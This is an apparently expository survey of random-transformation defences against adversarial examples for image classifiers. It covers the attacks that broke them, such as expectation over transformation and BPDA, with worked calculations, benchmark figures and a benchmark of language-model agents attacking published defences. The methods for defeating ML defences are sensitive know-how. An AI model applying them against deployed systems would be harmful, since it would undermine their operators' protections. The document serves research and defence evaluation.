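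The key is also very short. Choosing among 12,528 outcomes takes less than 14 bits, while choosing a random order for all 89,401 pixels of the original image would take about 1.3 million. If the image keeps its original size, the defence can place it in only 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and the position of one altered pixel determines the positions of all the others. But a longer key alone would not fix the defence, because even a full random permutation of the pixels fails when it is applied after the attack.

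### The image moves with the perturbation

Let P be a random permutation of the pixel values, x the image and δ the attacker's perturbation. Leaving out the mask, which cancels, the two settings compare as follows:

Coding: π⁻¹(π(X) XOR N) = X XOR π⁻¹(N)

Images: P(x + δ) = P(x) + P(δ)

In the coding case, the sender permutes the codeword before the attack and the receiver reverses the permutation afterwards. This restores the codeword's original order but moves the errors to random positions in it, because the errors go through only the reversal.

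In the image case, the defender acts only after the attack, and this step moves the image and the perturbation together. A pixel the attacker brightened is still brighter wherever it ends up.

Taken alone, P(δ) is as random as Lipton's proof requires, because the attacker chose δ without knowing P, so every rearrangement of δ is equally likely. But the harm depends on how the perturbation lines up with the image, and the permutation preserves that alignment. Undoing the permutation does not help the defender, because P⁻¹(P(x + δ)) is x + δ, the attacked image.

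A mask has the same problem, because adding a secret random pattern to the pixel values and then subtracting it also returns x + δ. If the defender leaves the pattern in, the network receives the attacked image with added noise, but this is a different defence that needs its own proof.

### A linear score

A linear classifier can illustrate this, though the calculation here is not a published result. The classifier computes the score w·x, a weighted sum of the d pixel values in the image x, and the sign of the score determines the class. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image shifts the score by w·δ.

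Suppose first that the model knows P and can rearrange its weights to match. Then

(Pw)·P(x + δ) = w·(x + δ).

The two sides add up the same products in a different order. The attack has exactly the same effect as it would without the defence, even if P is secret and the defender draws a new one for every image.

Now suppose that the model does not know P and keeps its weights where they are. Over all permutations, each weight meets each pixel value equally often, so the average score of an image is

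(Σw)(Σx)/d,

the sum of the weights times the sum of the pixel values, divided by d. For fixed weights, this depends only on the image's mean brightness.

If four pixels have weights 2, 1, −1 and −1, an attacker who may change each pixel by 1 raises the first two and lowers the last two.

| Image | Pixel values | Score if the model knows P | Average score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 9 | 3 |
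| B | 2, 2, 3, 5 | −2 | 3 |
| B after the attack | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |

A model that is given the permutation P can tell A and B apart, but the attack moves B into the wrong class. If the model is not given P, the attack does not change the average score, but A and B get the same average because the permutation removes the image's content along with the perturbation.

The same two cases arise with more complex models. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, can learn a fixed permutation by learning its weights in a different order. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, found that such a network scored 59.3% on CIFAR-10 with or without a fixed permutation. A convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels, fell from 88.9% to 57.3%.

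A fresh random permutation of each image's pixels removes all information from their order, so a model can use only the histogram (how often each pixel value occurs).

Practical defences therefore use milder transformations, such as small shifts and resizing, which leave the image recognisable. They can help only if the transformation disturbs the perturbation more than it disturbs the image. An attacker who knows the range of transformations can look for a perturbation that survives most of them. Training the model to tolerate the transformations helps it classify clean images but brings the defence closer to the first case, in which the transformation does not affect the attack.

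### Nobody encodes a photograph

In Lipton's setting, the sender can add redundancy using a code suited to random errors and apply the key before the adversary sees anything. A photograph has some redundancy, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but nobody designed it to let a decoder correct errors. The attacker also has access to the photograph before the defender can apply any key.

A camera that shared a key with the classifier could protect image files from tampering in transit. It could encode each file with Lipton's method, and the receiver would recover the exact file for the classifier as long as the adversary flipped few enough bits. This would not help against someone who puts a sticker on the object before the camera takes the picture, or who uploads an image they have prepared themselves.

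Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, work out what a classifier could gain from encoded inputs. They start with any classification task where the classifier makes few errors on ordinary inputs but many under attack. The attacker's budget limits how many entries of the input they may change, as in coding theory, rather than how far each entry may move. From this task they construct a new one in which every input arrives with two additions:

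- a digital signature on the original input
- the public key for checking that signature, encoded with an error-correcting code.

The classifier first checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier labels the input as before; otherwise it reports tampering and gives no label. An attacker who alters the signed part of the input has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible in polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker could also try to substitute their own public key and sign the altered input with the matching private key. The error-correcting code prevents this, because turning the encoded key into another valid one takes more changes than the budget allows.

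In the new task, an efficient attacker therefore causes hardly any more errors than the classifier makes on ordinary inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge signatures and does about as well as on the original task. Conversely, Garg and colleagues prove that if a classifier is safer against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, and a computer can efficiently generate the task's inputs, then some problems must be hard to solve even on average. This kind of defence therefore needs cryptographic assumptions, whereas Lipton's construction does not if the two parties share enough random bits.

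The signature detects changes but does not correct them, so an attacker can always make the classifier refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues do not count this as a successful attack. For systems that must answer, such as a real-time traffic sign reader, they construct a separate artificial task with two labels. Efficient attackers almost never succeed on this task, but attackers with unlimited computing power can make the classifier's answers no better than guesses. They leave open whether anything similar is possible for practical tasks such as image classification.

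All of this protection comes from whoever prepares the inputs. A defence that receives an ordinary, possibly altered image has no signature to check.

### What a real conversion would be worth

Suppose a defender could leave the image in place and randomise only the perturbation. In the earlier linear example, signs chosen by the attacker moved the score about 55 times as far as random signs, and the same reasoning works for any number of pixels. Let each of the d weights be either +m or −m, and let the attacker change every value by ε.

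If the attacker matches the signs of the changes to the signs of the weights, every product is +εm and the score moves by εmd. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why even linear models have adversarial examples. The limit on each change stays the same as images get larger, but the total effect grows with the number of values. They tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of the full range.

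If the signs are random, each product is +εm or −εm with equal probability. The average shift is zero. The variance of each product is ε²m², and variances of independent terms add up, so the variance of the total is dε²m². Its square root gives the typical shift, εm√d. Dividing the two results gives

εmd / (εm√d) = √d.

The ratio does not depend on ε or m. It is about 518 for a 299 × 299 colour image and 55 for CIFAR-10. Random signs very rarely move the score nearly as far in the attacker's direction as the signs the attacker chooses. For CIFAR-10, the probability that they move it even a tenth as far is less than one in four million, by a standard bound.

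Equal weights are the best case for the defender. In general the ratio is Σ|w| / √(Σw²), which is smaller when a few weights dominate. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio drops from 55 to about 44. If only 100 of the 3,072 values affect the score, it is at most 10.

Permuting the perturbation without randomising its signs would also leave a weakness, because the attacker could brighten every pixel equally, and no permutation changes that perturbation. If 55% of the weights were positive, this would move the score a tenth as far as the full attack, or about 5.5 times as far as random signs typically do. Lipton's adversary cannot flip every bit in the same way, because the number of errors is limited.

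The PRBench measurements by Zhang and colleagues give an idea of the gain for neural networks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that got every image wrong under AutoAttack would get about 92.6% of all images right under random noise of the same maximum size, counting its errors on clean images. About 90% of the correctly classified images stayed correct on at least 99 of 100 random draws of the noise.

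A conversion would also make robust models much faster to train. In the same benchmark, adversarial training with PGD took ten times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy from 94.85% to 83.83%, and the resulting network had 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training on random noise took no longer than ordinary training and gave 94.17% clean accuracy. If attacks behaved like random noise, the noise-trained network would have about 93% accuracy under attack, twice that of the adversarially trained network against real attacks.

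This gain would shrink at larger perturbation limits. With noise of up to 0.12 per colour value, almost four times the usual limit, the ordinary network kept only 47% of its correct answers and the noise-trained one kept 70%.

An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues helps explain why training on noise cannot replace the conversion. They trained a network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. Its error rate on adversarial examples was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. They point out that random noise has an expected effect of zero on any linear score, so training rarely includes a difficult input.

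A partial conversion protects much less than a full one. When Fawzi and colleagues confined the attacker to a random 1% of the dimensions on four networks, the smallest successful perturbations were only 10.4 to 11 times as long as unrestricted ones, close to the factor of ten that their √(d/m) formula predicts. They also built perturbations only from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". This left the attacker about one dimension for every 228 in the image, so the formula predicts a perturbation about 15 times as long. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

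## Averaging over the randomness: how gradient attacks broke random transformations

Random transformations worked well in early tests, where attackers ignored the randomness or prepared for only a few of the possible draws. They failed once attackers optimised a perturbation against the whole range of draws, which takes only a small change to PGD.

### The first defences and their claims

Xie and colleagues tested their resizing and padding defence against three attackers. The first attacked the bare network, unaware of the random steps. The second assumed that the image always kept its original size and sat in the centre of the frame. The third, the best prepared, looked for a perturbation that worked on 21 chosen combinations of size and position. One method the attackers used was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches step by step for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.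 It reduced the accuracy of an undefended Inception-v3 network to zero. With the random steps in place, the network kept 96.9% accuracy against the first attacker, 97.4% against the second and 62.9% against the third.

Shifting an image by even one pixel often made the attack fail. If the defence enlarges every image to 330 × 330 pixels, the image can be placed in only four positions within the 331 × 331 frame. Perturbations built for three of these positions almost always succeeded there, but in the fourth the network classified 70.2% of the images correctly. Xie and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples rarely carry over from one random draw to another. They accepted that an attack on all 12,528 outcomes would be stronger, but called it "computationally impossible".

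Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested several ways to clean an image before classification. Three of them are random:

- Cropping takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions.
- Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and reconstructs the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them.
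- Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs. For each patch of the input, it finds the ten most similar patches in a store of one million and picks one at random.

With quilting, none of the attacker's own pixels reach the network. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had the network but did not know about the transformation, and 90% when the attacker did not have the network either. They argued that the defence should be hard to get around because the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for the entire distribution of transformed images, and because the patch selection has no useful gradient.

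In 2018, Dhillon and colleagues randomised the network instead of the image. Their method, stochastic activation pruning, sets a random subset of the neurons in each layer to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. The probability that a neuron is set to zero depends on the size of its output. They tested the method only against attacks that take a single step along the gradient.

### The average gradient

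Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness. Let t be a random transformation and L(t(x), y) the network's loss on the transformed image. On a single draw, PGD would follow the gradient for that draw alone. An EOT attack instead tries to raise the average loss over all draws:

∇ E[ L(t(x), y) ] = E[ ∇L(t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · ( ∇L(t₁(x), y) + … + ∇L(tₘ(x), y) )

E is the average over the defence's random choices, and t₁ to tₘ are m independent draws that the attacker makes on their own copy of the defence. The equality holds because an average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

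A small sample is enough because the errors in the individual gradients partly cancel. For one colour value, let μ be the true average gradient and σ² the variance of the gradient from one draw. The sum of m independent gradients has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves

mσ² / m² = σ²/m.

The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√m, so four times as many draws halve the error.

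PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so what matters is how often the sample gets the sign right. Suppose that σ is five times μ and that the gradients follow a bell curve. A single draw then has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 30 draws 86% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98% of the time.

Only the spread of the gradients matters in this calculation, not the number of possible transformations. An attacker does not have to try all 12,528 outcomes of the resizing defence, just as a pollster does not have to interview a whole country. The attacker should still draw new transformations at every step. Xie and colleagues' best-prepared attacker used the same 21 combinations throughout, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attributes that attack's weakness to overfitting, since the perturbation came to suit those combinations and worked less well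 on others.

### Steps without a useful gradient

Averaging does not help if every gradient is zero or undefined, as with JPEG compression, which rounds numbers, or quilting, which picks patches from a stored set. Attackers handle these steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the defence and the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives of each step from the loss back to the pixels. With BPDA, the attacker leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the network receives the same input as it would in use. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth function that approximates it.

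For many defences, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. If g is the transformation, f is the network, and g(x) looks much like x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1. The attacker runs the image through g, computes the gradient of f at g(x), and applies that gradient directly to x. For example, if the defence rounds a colour value from 120 to 128, the attacker computes how the loss would change if 128 increased slightly, and adjusts the 120 accordingly.

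Defenders cannot easily avoid this, because g(x) has to resemble x for the network to recognise the transformed image. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also found that the attack became many times weaker or failed completely when they used the smooth replacement in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

### The breaks of 2018 and 2020

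Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven of the defences relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

On ImageNet, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attempted the harder task of making the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random for each of 1,000 images. EOT reduced the accuracy of a network defended by resizing and padding to 0%, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues had tried. It succeeded on every image at a budget of about 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong on all ten runs.

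EOT alone broke random cropping. For total variance minimisation and quilting, they combined EOT with BPDA and used the identity function on the backward pass. The strongest of these defences also dropped to 0% accuracy, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. After talking to Guo and colleagues, they added that the defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process, which would then act as a kind of key.

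The attack on activation pruning needed only ten random draws per step. It cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. The attackers also had to fix exploding gradients, caused by the defence dividing by numbers very close to zero.

The same paper lists signs that an attack has failed for lack of a useful gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
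- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with access.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Xie and colleagues' results showed the first of these signs. Their best-prepared attacker reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8% with one large gradient step, but only to 62.9% with the many-step Carlini–Wagner attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves little margin for a different random transformation.

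By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the thirteen defences they examined with existing techniques. Often the defenders had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without tailoring it to their own.

Averaging helped even where the network itself was not random. Xiao and colleagues' defence, one of the thirteen, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging gradients over up to 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and reached 100% success on CIFAR-10. Another defence, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the prediction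 is suspiciously stable. The attackers made their images respond to noise, measured over 40 random draws, as a clean image of another class would, and again succeeded every time. Both sets of figures come from the appendix to a later paper by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, who repeated the attacks.

### BaRT: more transformations

In 2019, Raff and colleagues responded to such attacks by adding much more randomness. Their Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) draws on a pool of 25 transformations. For each image, it randomly chooses several transformations, their order and the strength of each. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among the types. Choosing five of the 25 gives about 6.4 million possible sequences, and choosing ten gives about 12 trillion, before counting the different strengths.

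Raff and colleagues tested BaRT on ImageNet against EOT combined with BPDA, and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate each one and used these networks on the backward pass.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the imitations weakened this test. They could not get the original code, so they rebuilt BaRT and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran the same 40-step attack, at a budget of 16/255, with different ways of computing the gradient. The full version had 88.1% accuracy on clean images, and a version limited to transformations with exact gradients had 87.4%. The table gives both versions' accuracy under attack.

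| Gradient on the backward pass | Full BaRT | Only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact gradients throughout | not applicable | 26.1% |

Using the trained imitations worked worse than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels across a 224 × 224 image. The networks had also trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. In a long sequence of transformations, one bad approximation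 can spoil the whole gradient.

At 25% accuracy under attack, BaRT still offered some protection, and other settings might have worked better. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried to build the strongest defence of this type. They started from a pool of 33 transformations, used only smooth versions, and tuned their strengths and probabilities with an automated search that maximised accuracy under attack. The resulting defence had 89.0% accuracy on clean Imagenette images and 70.8% under a standard EOT attack. It looked far better than adversarial training, which reached 37.1%.

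Sitawarin and colleagues then improved the attack, mainly by making its gradients less noisy. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. They instead averaged the network's class scores over the draws, then used the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class as the loss. They also gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that vary less between draws and used momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next so that random errors cancel. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 6.3%.

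All three changes mattered. With only the improved momentum, accuracy stopped falling at 23%, and with the other two changes but no momentum, it stopped at 51%. Among the attacks compared, those with lower gradient variance were more successful. The attacks also needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten are usually enough for a network without randomness.

AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary classifiers, did much worse. Even with gradients averaged over ten draws, it left the tuned defence with 85.5% accuracy. One reason is that its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. A random classifier may make a single error by chance, so the attacker does better to keep going until it misclassifies the image on most draws.

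The results were less one-sided on CIFAR-10, where the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the new attack, compared with 45.3% for adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the random defence on adversarial examples, it reached 41.3%. On Imagenette the same training raised accuracy to only 8.7%. They attributed this to the computation the attack required, which limited them to 50 steps per training image, far too few to produce strong examples.

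### Whether the averaging was necessary

These results suggested that random defences stop ordinary attacks and that attackers need EOT to get past them. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing the averaging. They reran five published attacks with the original code but only one random draw per step, using smaller steps in three cases and more steps in the other two.

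| Defence | Gradients computed with averaging | Success | Gradients computed without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (Guo) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding (Xie) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning (Dhillon) | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Largest outputs only (Xiao) | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise test (Roth) | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

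The attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible took 200 gradients per image. Against random crops, the attacker used one crop at each step, although the defence classified each image by majority vote over 30 crops. Only the defences in the first two rows use random preprocessing in the strict sense. Dhillon's method randomises the network, Roth's uses random noise to detect attacks, and Xiao's is not random.

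Gao and colleagues attribute the result to implicit averaging across steps. In the earlier example, where a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, a colour value moves in the right direction on about 116 of 200 steps and in the wrong direction on about 84, for an average net gain of 32 steps. It ends up on the right side of its starting point about 99% of the time. Small steps matter because a value that moves too far in one step hits the limit of the budget, and the projection then erases part of the movement accumulated over earlier steps.

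A standard result on noisy gradient methods, which Sitawarin and colleagues use to explain their own attack, points the same way. For smooth and convex problems, the error after T steps shrinks roughly like

1/T + σ/√T.

Averaging m draws at each step replaces σ by σ/√m, so the noise term becomes σ/√(mT), which depends only on the total number of gradients, mT. Ten steps with 20 draws each and 200 steps with one draw each therefore reduce the noise equally, but the longer run has the smaller first term. The formula is only a guide, because attacks on neural networks are not convex problems and PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient.

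A test with random rotations compared the two options, using 50 gradients per image for each. The defence rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees, which moves nearly every pixel. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both succeeded 100% of the time. When the attacker had to reach a particular wrong class, both succeeded 99.0% of the time.

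EOT did help when the defence was random enough. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to images with values from 0 to 1, making the noise typically about 16 times as large as the attacker's budget. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack reached the chosen wrong class 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 single-draw steps. At half that noise level, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps.

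Even with noise this heavy, more than a third of the attacks succeeded without averaging. The noise also makes images hard to recognise, so the defender has to train the network to cope with it. Gao and colleagues prove in a simple model that this training weakens the defence.

They recommend that anyone testing a defence tune an ordinary attack before trying a complicated one. If only the complicated attack appears in a paper, readers may think the defence at least keeps out less capable attackers. But they don't advise testers to give up EOT, since an attack that averages can still be stronger.

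### Defences since 2024

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan combined random changes to the image with an ensemble. Their classifier receives copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Perturbations computed against it resembled the attacker's target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

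Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions had hidden the useful gradients. In their tests, the defence initially seemed to have 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Standard adaptive techniques reduced both figures by more than two-thirds at the usual budget of 8/255.

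Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, try to make averaging useless. They argue that earlier random defences failed because the gradients for different draws point in similar directions, so averaging reveals what they share. DRIFT places four small learned filters in front of an existing classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Training pushes the filters' gradients towards unrelated directions while keeping the predictions the same.

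On ImageNet, a ResNet-v2 classifier with DRIFT had 84.7% accuracy on clean images and 53.8% under a 40-step PGD attack with EOT at a budget of 4/255. Most of this robustness came from training the filters to have unrelated gradients, since accuracy under attack was only 3.7% with filters trained without that aim. Guesmi and Shafique highlight a higher figure, 60.2%, from an attack that also used BPDA with the identity function. But the attacker can compute the filters' gradients exactly and has no reason to approximate them. The approximation weakened the attack, as Sitawarin and colleagues had found with BaRT.

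The main tests average only five draws per step. In an appendix, Guesmi and Shafique vary this number for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the budget of the main tests, averaging over 20 draws instead of five cuts the reported robust accuracy by a third, and the accuracy is still falling. If DRIFT picks each of its four filters equally often, five draws miss at least one filter in 77% of the steps, while 20 draws do so in about 1%. An attacker could instead compute one gradient through each filter and average the four, which gives the exact average with less computation than five random draws.

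Guesmi and Shafique also checked for hidden gradients. They plotted the loss around an image along two random directions, averaging over 128 draws, far more than in any of the attacks, and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. One would expect a flat surface anyway, since random directions hardly affect even an undefended classifier. The checks suggest that the gradients are accurate, but not that 40 steps are enough to exploit them. Until someone runs a longer attack with exact averages, the figures for 20 draws are the better estimate of DRIFT's robustness, though still only an upper bound.

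*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses random preprocessing against a different kind of attack, which makes a vision transformer slower and more expensive to run without changing its answer. The attack targets models that save computing time by dropping image patches that seem unimportant. It alters the image slightly so that every patch seems important. MOAT resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and applies JPEG compression.

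In a test on 500 ImageNet images, the attack undid 60.6% of one model's computing savings without MOAT and 7.5% with it. The preprocessing also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 76.5%.

The attacker in this test knew the model and its method of dropping patches, but did not take MOAT into account. Goyal and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but do not report one. They argue that the random resizing would force an attacker to use EOT, which would require much more computation, and that the rounding in JPEG compression makes gradients unreliable.

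Attackers had dealt with all of these obstacles by 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke random resizing with EOT and JPEG compression with BPDA. Guo and colleagues had already judged in 2017 that median filtering would probably be a weak defence, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. An attack on computing time uses a different loss, so the old results do not prove that MOAT would fail, but its defenders have given little reason to expect it to hold. The argument that extra computation will deter attackers is also weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write that if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, robustness "has not increased". Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that the attacker may not need EOT against mild randomness, such as a 10% change in size.

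### Automated testing of defences

All the breaks described so far needed researchers to study a defence and adapt an attack to it. Few defences get that much attention, and Tramèr and colleagues thought that a fixed procedure could not replace this work. Unlike a fixed procedure, AI agents that read papers and write code can adapt the attack to each defence.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark by Nicholas Carlini, Javier Rando and colleagues, measures how well language-model agents break published defences. The agent receives a defence with its code and has to produce images that fool it within the stated budget. The benchmark also includes simplified defences like those students get as exercises. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the real defences. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

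The gap suggests that the difficulty came more from research code, which is often long, disorganised and hard to run, than from the ideas behind the attacks. These results date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do. If agents could do this work reliably, defenders could run a serious adaptive attack before publication, including the longer runs and larger samples that the evaluations of DRIFT and MOAT still lack.

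## Why a model trained to tolerate the randomness loses its protection

Mild randomness hardly hinders an attacker, so a defender may use more of it and then train the network on transformed images to recover the accuracy lost. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence, because the transformations give little protection to a network that classifies transformed images well.

### Invariance

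A classifier F is *invariant* to a set of transformations if none of them ever changes its prediction:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t and every image x.

"Every image" includes images that an attacker has altered. If F misclassifies x + δ without the random transformation, an invariant F gives the same wrong label to t(x + δ) for every t the defence can draw. The defended and undefended classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples, and the attacker can ignore the random step.

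A useful defence must be nearly invariant to its own randomness on clean images, because a prediction that changes from draw to draw is wrong on some of them. In a blog post about their paper, Gao and colleagues describe training on transformed images as "teaching the model to ignore pre-processing altogether".

Despite this argument, the defence could still help in two ways. First, training changes the network, so the retrained network may be more robust than the original even if the random step ends up useless. Second, training enforces invariance only on images like those in the training set, so a network could in principle answer consistently on clean photographs but not on attacked ones.

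### A defence on the number line

Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with inputs that are single numbers. Half belong to class −1 and follow a bell curve centred at −1 with variance 1. The other half belong to class +1 and follow the same curve centred at +1. The best classifier outputs +1 if the number is positive and −1 otherwise. The attacker may shift each number by up to 0.5, and always shifts it towards the other class.

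The defence adds a random number θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, to each input before classification. The sum has variance 2, so √2 appears in the formulas. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z.

Without a defence, an input from class +1 is positive with probability Φ(1) = 0.841. An attack moves the class's centre from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the probability to Φ(0.5) = 0.691. Class −1 gives the same values by symmetry.

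Without retraining, the boundary stays at 0 even though the noise moves the two centres to 0 and 2. Clean accuracy is (Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2))/2 = 0.711. Accuracy under attack is (Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2))/2 = 0.609.

When the model is retrained on the noisy inputs, the best boundary lies halfway between the new centres, at 1. Clean accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 and accuracy under attack to Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638.

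The defender now classifies each input many times with fresh noise and takes a majority vote. After retraining, the noise pushes an input up as often as down relative to the boundary, so a positive input gets +1 on most draws and a negative one gets −1. The vote therefore reproduces the undefended classifier.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack. The table also shows the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, and how often the defended classifier gives the same label as the undefended one.

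| Stage | Same label as undefended | Correct when clean | Correct under attack | Robustness as Gao and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 75.0% | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 81.8% | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 100% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

On the paper's measure, which leaves out inputs that the noise itself spoils, noise makes the classifier more robust, and retraining and voting remove that gain. But noise never increases the number of correct answers under attack. Out of 1,000 inputs, the undefended classifier gets 841 right and loses 150 of them to the attacker, leaving 691. With noise and no retraining, it loses 130 of the 841 to the noise and only 102 to the attacker, leaving 609.

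The noise also affects the two classes differently. It moves class −1 onto the boundary, where the model misclassifies half of its inputs before any attack. Of the rest, only 72% stay correct under attack, a smaller share than without a defence. Class +1 moves away from the boundary, and 93% of its correctly classified inputs stay correct under attack. The overall measure rises because class +1 now supplies about two-thirds of the correct answers.

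Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is "robustness" only in an unusual sense, produced by the errors that the defence introduces.

### The theorem

Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting robustness strictly decreases as the defended classifier becomes more invariant. They define invariance as the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers agree. Gao and colleagues make four assumptions:

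- The defence only adds θ to the input, and the classifier compares the result with a boundary k.
- The defender increases invariance by moving k.
- Majority voting comes only after this adjustment, and uses a large number of votes.
- θ has mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker's budget is 1.

The proof uses derivatives with respect to k to show that, as k increases from 0 towards 1, invariance and clean accuracy rise throughout while the robustness measure falls. Voting then raises invariance to 100% and returns clean accuracy and the robustness measure to their undefended values.

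A budget of 1 makes the result weaker than it sounds. The attacker can then shift both classes to the same centre, 0, so that attacked inputs carry no information about their class. Every classifier in the proof gets exactly half of them right, with or without noise. The robustness measure is therefore 0.5 divided by clean accuracy, and it has to fall whenever clean accuracy rises. It starts at 59.4% without a defence, jumps to 70.4% with untrained noise, drops to 65.8% after retraining and ends at 59.4%. (The appendix prints 67.7% for the second value in one place and 70.4% in another; the formula gives 70.4%.)

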